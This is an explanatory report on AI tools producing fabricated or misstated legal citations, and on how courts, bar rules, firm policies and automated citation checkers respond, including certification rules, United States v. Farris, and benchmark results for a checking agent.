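The danger is greater for errors that the tool has not reduced. In the following example, with made-up numbers, a new tool nearly eliminates invented cases but misstates holdings as often as before. Lawyers in the example catch either kind of error whenever they check a citation.

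| Per 1,000 citations | Old tool, 20% unchecked | New tool, 20% unchecked | New tool, none checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases in the draft | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Misstated holdings in the draft | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Invented cases filed | 12 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Misstated holdings filed | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The new tool makes lawyers' drafts much better. But if lawyers stop opening cases because every case turns out to exist, five times as many misstated holdings reach the court, and total errors rise from 22 to about 50. No study has measured how much less lawyers check when they get a better tool, though research on automation bias suggests that they do check less. Better models therefore don't remove the need to deter careless filing. Lawyers still have as much reason to read a case, even when they have less reason to look it up to confirm that it exists.

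### Errors about real cases

A model can misquote a real decision for much the same reason that it invents one. It may have learned roughly what the case is about and then write a sentence that sounds like the court. The High Court in London warned in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that AI may attribute passages to a genuine source that does not contain them. Heather Hersh's 16 fabricated quotations in *Fletcher* were of this kind.

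Web search helps AI models much more with finding a source than with describing it accurately. Fan and colleagues measured the two separately for questions about academic research. Search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source didn't support was still 51.6%, down from 73.8%. Claude Opus 4.5's unsupported share fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported claims remained partly because the models couldn't open many papers in PDF form, so a legal database that supplies the full text of decisions may produce better results.

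An AI tool that has the text available can still give a wrong answer when none of the text supports the point. Demir tested this with passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case. Six language models had to choose which of five holdings the court had attributed to that case, or answer that none of them fit. When Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, the models chose a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. Most were small, inexpensive models using little reasoning, so the strongest models might do better. A research tool with the same tendency would give a lawyer the nearest available case even when no case supports the argument.

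False quotations and misstated holdings take longer to catch than invented cases. A lawyer has to search the decision for the quoted words, then read enough of it to see what the court decided and whether the cited passage comes from the ruling or from a dissent.

An AI tool can cite a real rule and still give the wrong answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An AI system answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day deadline for appeals. But the next part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong. A lawyer who looked up only the cited provision would not find the error.

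The automated checkers in Liu and colleagues' benchmark also had more trouble with these subtle errors than with invented cases. Opponents and judges are likely to miss more of them too, for the same reason the author did. Charlotin's list may therefore understate how common they are, even though more than 40% of its cases include real authorities cited for the wrong point.

Even when judges notice these errors, they may be less willing to punish them because a misstated holding can be an honest misreading. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer used phantom quotations and misattributed authority. The majority criticized the lawyer but imposed no sanction. Judge Hamilton dissented, arguing that the court should have punished these errors as it had hallucinated citations in other recent cases.

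## Rules and checks that act before filing

By the time a judge punishes a lawyer for a false citation, the opponent or the court has usually done the checking that the lawyer skipped. Liu and colleagues call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied". They would put more effort into software that checks citations, free access to court decisions, and guidance for people without lawyers. Courts have mostly taken the easier step of requiring filers to state how they prepared or checked their filings.

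### Disclosure and certification

A disclosure rule requires filers to say whether they used AI, while a certification rule requires them to say that a person checked the result. The federal court for northern Texas has a disclosure rule. Yeary (2026) reports on the Drug and Device Law blog that filers there who use generative AI must disclose it on the first page of the brief, and that the judge can order them to identify the parts it helped prepare.

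Judge Nina Wang, who fined Mike Lindell's lawyers, requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a statement about whether they used AI, under the Colorado federal district court's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*. Anyone who used AI must also certify that a person reviewed its language for accuracy and that every citation refers to a real authority. Someone challenged what appears to be this order, arguing among other things that it amounted to legislating from the bench, but the judge found no merit in the arguments, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The federal court for western North Carolina is stricter and requires lawyers to certify that they did not use AI to prepare the brief, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

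Labels are supposed to show judges which briefs to double-check and to keep human and machine work visibly separate. In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, Joe Patrice of Above the Law called labeling rules "well-intentioned" but predicted that they would soon be useless. Software companies are putting AI into almost everything lawyers use, so a lawyer who followed the rule diligently would have to label every filing.

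Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs, and 20 of them contain false citations, all produced with AI. If 100 briefs carry an AI label, a clerk who checks only those will find false citations in one of every five. If 900 carry the label, the clerk will find them in one of every 45, barely better than the one in 50 expected from picking briefs at random.

A label also works only if the filer knows that AI was used and discloses it honestly. The Louisiana lawyer who did not realize that Westlaw Precision included AI-assisted research could not have disclosed it. A certificate that somebody checked the citations stays useful longer than a label as AI spreads, because it is still informative when every brief involves AI.

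### The Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule

In late 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that a person had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, including the citations and legal analysis, and approved it (Strench, 2023). A filer who broke the rule would risk sanctions or having the document struck.

Judges, professors and practitioners sent in thirteen comments. Elrod writes that many commenters considered the rule unnecessary because Rule 11 and the federal appellate rules already required lawyers to give courts accurate information. A commentary in Texas Lawbook also warned that "satellite litigation", or side disputes over the certificate, could hinder legitimate uses of AI. The three judges who had studied the question recommended dropping the rule. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its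 website instead. Several law scholars told Law360 they hoped other courts would take note, and one judge withdrew his own AI order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

The commenters were right that the certificate would have added little to lawyers' legal duties. It could still have reminded lawyers of those duties, but they often sign court papers without thinking about what the signature certifies. One lawyer in *Lexos v. Overstock* told the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas that he had not checked the quotations or citations because none had caught his attention. He had relied on the two colleagues he took to be the drafters. A certificate that specifically mentioned citations might have prompted him to ask whether they had checked them.

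Heather Hersh would have had to choose one of the two statements before filing her brief in *Fletcher*. That might have prompted her to check her quotations. Given her evasive answers later, she might instead have signed a false certificate, but that would at least have given the court a clear misstatement to punish.

The Tenth Circuit has adopted the kind of rule that the Fifth rejected. It proposed the rule in September 2026 and posted the final version in November. The court's clerk acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted papers that nobody had checked properly, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) reports that, from the start of 2027, lawyers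 and self-represented litigants who use AI must certify that a person verified every cited authority and quotation. The penalties include fines, payment of some of the opponent's legal fees, and dismissal of the appeal. The court can also treat the affected issue as waived, in which case the client loses that argument.

Connecticut's state judges imposed a similar duty in June 2026 and threatened case-ending sanctions, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

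There is little evidence on whether such rules reduce false citations. The federal court for eastern Texas already had a rule about AI when it reported "an increasing number of filings" containing unverified AI output, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The court extended the duty to verify to all litigants from December 2025. The earlier rule did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it, since AI use was growing and some of the bad filings may have come from people without lawyers.

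### Rules for every filing

Florida has avoided the question of what counts as using AI. Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a paper in its state courts represents that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited, whether or not AI was involved. In *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, the Florida Supreme Court explains that it mainly wanted a uniform replacement for local orders that required disclosure or certification of AI use. The rule meets Patrice's objection because it works the same way if every filing involves AI.

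Texas proposed a more detailed version in June 2026. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would promise that they had read through the filing and confirmed that it was accurate, expressly including that it had no invented citations, quotations or holdings. The draft limits a separate promise, that the filing is not groundless, to what the signer knows or believes after a reasonable inquiry, but it does not limit the accuracy promise in this way. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed a fake could therefore be in breach.

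The draft softens this by telling judges to presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. Before striking a paper or dismissing a case, a judge would have to try a lesser sanction or explain why one would not be enough. An official comment says the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret real authorities, but judges will still have to decide when a bad reading of a case becomes a fabricated holding.

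The Supreme Court of Texas expected the rule to take effect on October 1. In early September, however, its *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary approval, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

California's proposal concerns professional discipline. The state's rule on candor toward courts already forbids lawyers from knowingly misquoting authority, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). But a lawyer who never opened the case can say they did not know the quotation was false. A new comment on the rule would close much of that gap by making verification part of the duty of candor. Lawyers would have to ensure that no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", whether or not AI supplied it.

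Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, describes a "growing epidemic" of AI-tainted filings by lawyers as the background to the changes. Midpage, which sells AI research tools to law firms, asked the bar to keep the candor comment technology-neutral and focused on the lawyer's diligence. The comment went unchanged into a second round of public consultation, which closed on August 6, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Demir reports that it too was still a proposal in October.

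ComplexDiscovery reports that a separate California bill would require lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and to disclose their use of AI in all documents they submit to a court.

Two proposals for the federal trial courts are not in force. Magistrate Judge Barksdale's suggested addition to Rule 11 uses nearly the same words as Florida's rule, and Rodriguez's amendments would specify what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves.

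| Court or body | Status | What the rule requires | Papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | In force | Disclose AI use on the first page | AI-assisted briefs |
| Fifth Circuit | Dropped | Certify that the filer used no AI or that a person checked the text | All filings |
| Tenth Circuit | In force from January 2027 | Certify that a person verified authorities and quotations | AI-assisted filings |
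| Florida state courts | In force | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | All filings |
| Texas state courts | Proposed | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | All filings |
| State Bar of California | Proposed | Verify cited authorities as part of the duty of candor | All filings |

### *United States v. Farris*

Appeals courts have also begun to describe what careful use of AI looks like. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the court had appointed Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, to challenge a client's sentence for drug trafficking. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that his main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the real authorities he had cited. The brief also said the court had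 reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one.

Howe admitted that one of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours without properly verifying it. At the six minutes per citation assumed earlier, he could have checked 20 citations in two hours.

The opinion lists six steps that may be relevant for lawyers who use AI:

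- review and validate what the AI produces
- consider telling clients about its use or getting their informed consent
- protect confidential information and legal privilege
- adopt firm-wide policies on AI
- bill ethically for AI-assisted work
- keep up with local guidelines

Only the review would have directly caught Howe's errors. Elsewhere in the opinion, the court was more specific about the review, telling lawyers to "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation". It also held that Howe could not leave supervision of the AI's work to staff. Its show-cause order required him to produce a copy of every cited authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis and explain any discrepancy. A lawyer who did the same before filing would find most fabricated citations.

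Howe confessed promptly, but the judges refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

### Training and firm policies

Some new rules put responsibility on the people who run law firms. California's proposals would require managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to adopt AI policies, and would require lawyers to instruct and supervise their assistants in using the technology. Yeary describes an order in which a Judge Kang tells parties to use AI only with "competent training, knowledge, and understanding" of its limits.

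Advice on what a policy should contain is fairly consistent. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, recommends treating AI output as unverified, pulling the original source for every cited case, checking the quotations, and having a supervisor sign off in writing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, endorses a complete review at the end of drafting and editing. An earlier check would miss any changes AI made afterward, such as those Harrison Howie blamed on ChatGPT in *Mattox*.

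The known failures suggest that policies and training are not enough on their own. Butler Snow had a written policy before *Johnson v. Dunn*, and Sullivan & Cromwell had mandatory training and a separate citation review. At Morgan & Morgan, the eight invented cases came from the firm's in-house AI platform, so a rule requiring approved tools would not have prevented them. Calvert reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let T. Michael Morgan appear in a case there, partly because Morgan had not shown that he had learned from the episode.

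These examples can't show how often policies succeed, since a fake citation that a firm catches internally never becomes a court case. Nobody seems to have compared firms with strict policies to similar firms without them. Armin Alimardani's study of trained students had no comparison group either.

Written proof of checking is probably worth more than a promise to check. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal that Rovini describes, the lawyer said he had checked the papers, but his side had cited at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings. More than half came after the opponent had raised the problem. A supervisor who asked for a copy of each case would have noticed that some were missing. A firm could also test its procedures by planting a few fake citations in drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

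### How automated checking works

Software can do part of this checking with simple database lookups. It finds each citation in a brief and splits it into its parts. For the mismatched citation from the Princeton experiment, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", it looks up page 348 in volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series. If no case begins there, the citation may be invented. In this example, a case with a different name begins there, so the name and the reference do not match.

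The software checks a quotation by searching the decision for the quoted words. Deciding whether the case supports the lawyer's point is harder because it requires understanding both the brief and the decision, which takes a person or a language model.

Liu and colleagues built an agent to do the whole task. The agent is a language model that has search tools and chooses what to look up next, and after each step it updates a written account of what it has learned about the citation. To test it, they took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. Some errors were small, such as changing a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" to one that "resides within those exclusions". They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, 258 of them wrong. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations,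 including 1,107 false ones.

With GPT-5 as the agent's model, it achieved 84.4% recall and a 55.0% F1 score. Recall is the share of false citations that the checker flags. Precision is the share of flagged citations that really are false. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the recall of 84.4% and the F1 score of 55.0% cover the same citations, precision was about 41%, so about six of every ten warnings were false alarms.

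The agent reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

### What false alarms would cost a court

False alarms would outnumber real finds by much more in ordinary briefs than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations were false, a far higher share than a clerk would normally see. The agent's implied precision means that it also flagged about 40% of the benchmark's genuine citations. If a clerk ran it on 100 briefs with 20 citations each, and 2% of the citations were false, the same rate would produce about 780 false alarms and at most 40 real finds.

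| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citations | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Genuine citations | 784 | 1,176 | 1,960 |
| Total | 818 | 1,182 | 2,000 |

Only 4% of the warnings are correct. At six minutes each, the clerk needs about 82 hours to check them and spends 78 of those hours on genuine citations. Checking all 2,000 citations by hand would take 200 hours, so the software saves more than half the work, but it misses six false citations.

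The real false-alarm rate might be lower. The agent also found several citation errors in old briefs to state supreme courts, so some of the benchmark's supposed false alarms may be the original lawyers' mistakes.

The burden looks much lighter if each lawyer runs the software before filing. In this example, a brief produces about eight warnings, which take 49 minutes to resolve, while checking all 20 citations takes two hours. The lawyer can probably also dismiss some warnings faster than a clerk could, because the lawyer knows the cases. But lawyers who trusted the software completely would check only the citations it flagged, and would file the six false ones it missed across the 100 briefs.

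A court could instead limit its own screening to whether each cited case exists and has the right name. This should produce far fewer false alarms, and a lawyer who expected the court to look up every case on the day of filing could hardly expect an invented one to go unnoticed. It would make detection much more certain than another increase in fines would. But it would miss false quotations and misstated holdings, which now make up much of the problem.

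No American court seems to have announced that it screens every filing this way. The judges in *Farris* found the false quotations by reading the briefs closely after an odd file name made them suspicious.

### Paid databases and newer models

Even a simple lookup will report real cases as fakes if its database is incomplete. Westlaw and Lexis have fuller collections than the free CourtListener, but they charge for access. Liu and colleagues attribute some of their agent's failures to missing public data on citations and page numbers. These gaps help explain its poor results on wrong page numbers.

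People face the same obstacle. Self-represented litigants rarely have a Westlaw subscription, and even Steven Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases when he turned to ChatGPT in *Mata*. A rule that requires everyone to verify citations is therefore harder on filers who cannot afford the databases. Free public access to decisions, with the page numbers that lawyers cite, would help both these filers and the software.

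Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than they were. The Princeton agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or nearly 90 for a brief with 20 citations. In October 2026 Demir tested a cheaper alternative called a decision model, which only gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. On the multiple-choice test of holdings described earlier, the best decision model was right 88.1% of the time when the correct answer was always among the choices, practically the same as the best ordinary language model tested. It cost about one cent per 1,000 questions.

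When none of the listed holdings was correct, the most cautious decision model, Jev, still picked one 30% of the time, compared with 38% for the best ordinary model. But its caution also led it to reject 26% of the sets that did contain the right holding, while the ordinary models rejected fewer than 8%. Demir halved the number of wrong citations, compared with using an ordinary model alone, by accepting that model's answer only if a decision model agreed and sending the rest to a person.

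These results come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well such models would check a real brief. The strongest models of 2026 also seem to have no published results on the Princeton benchmark. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its successors would probably be better at judging what a case says, but they would still need access to its text.
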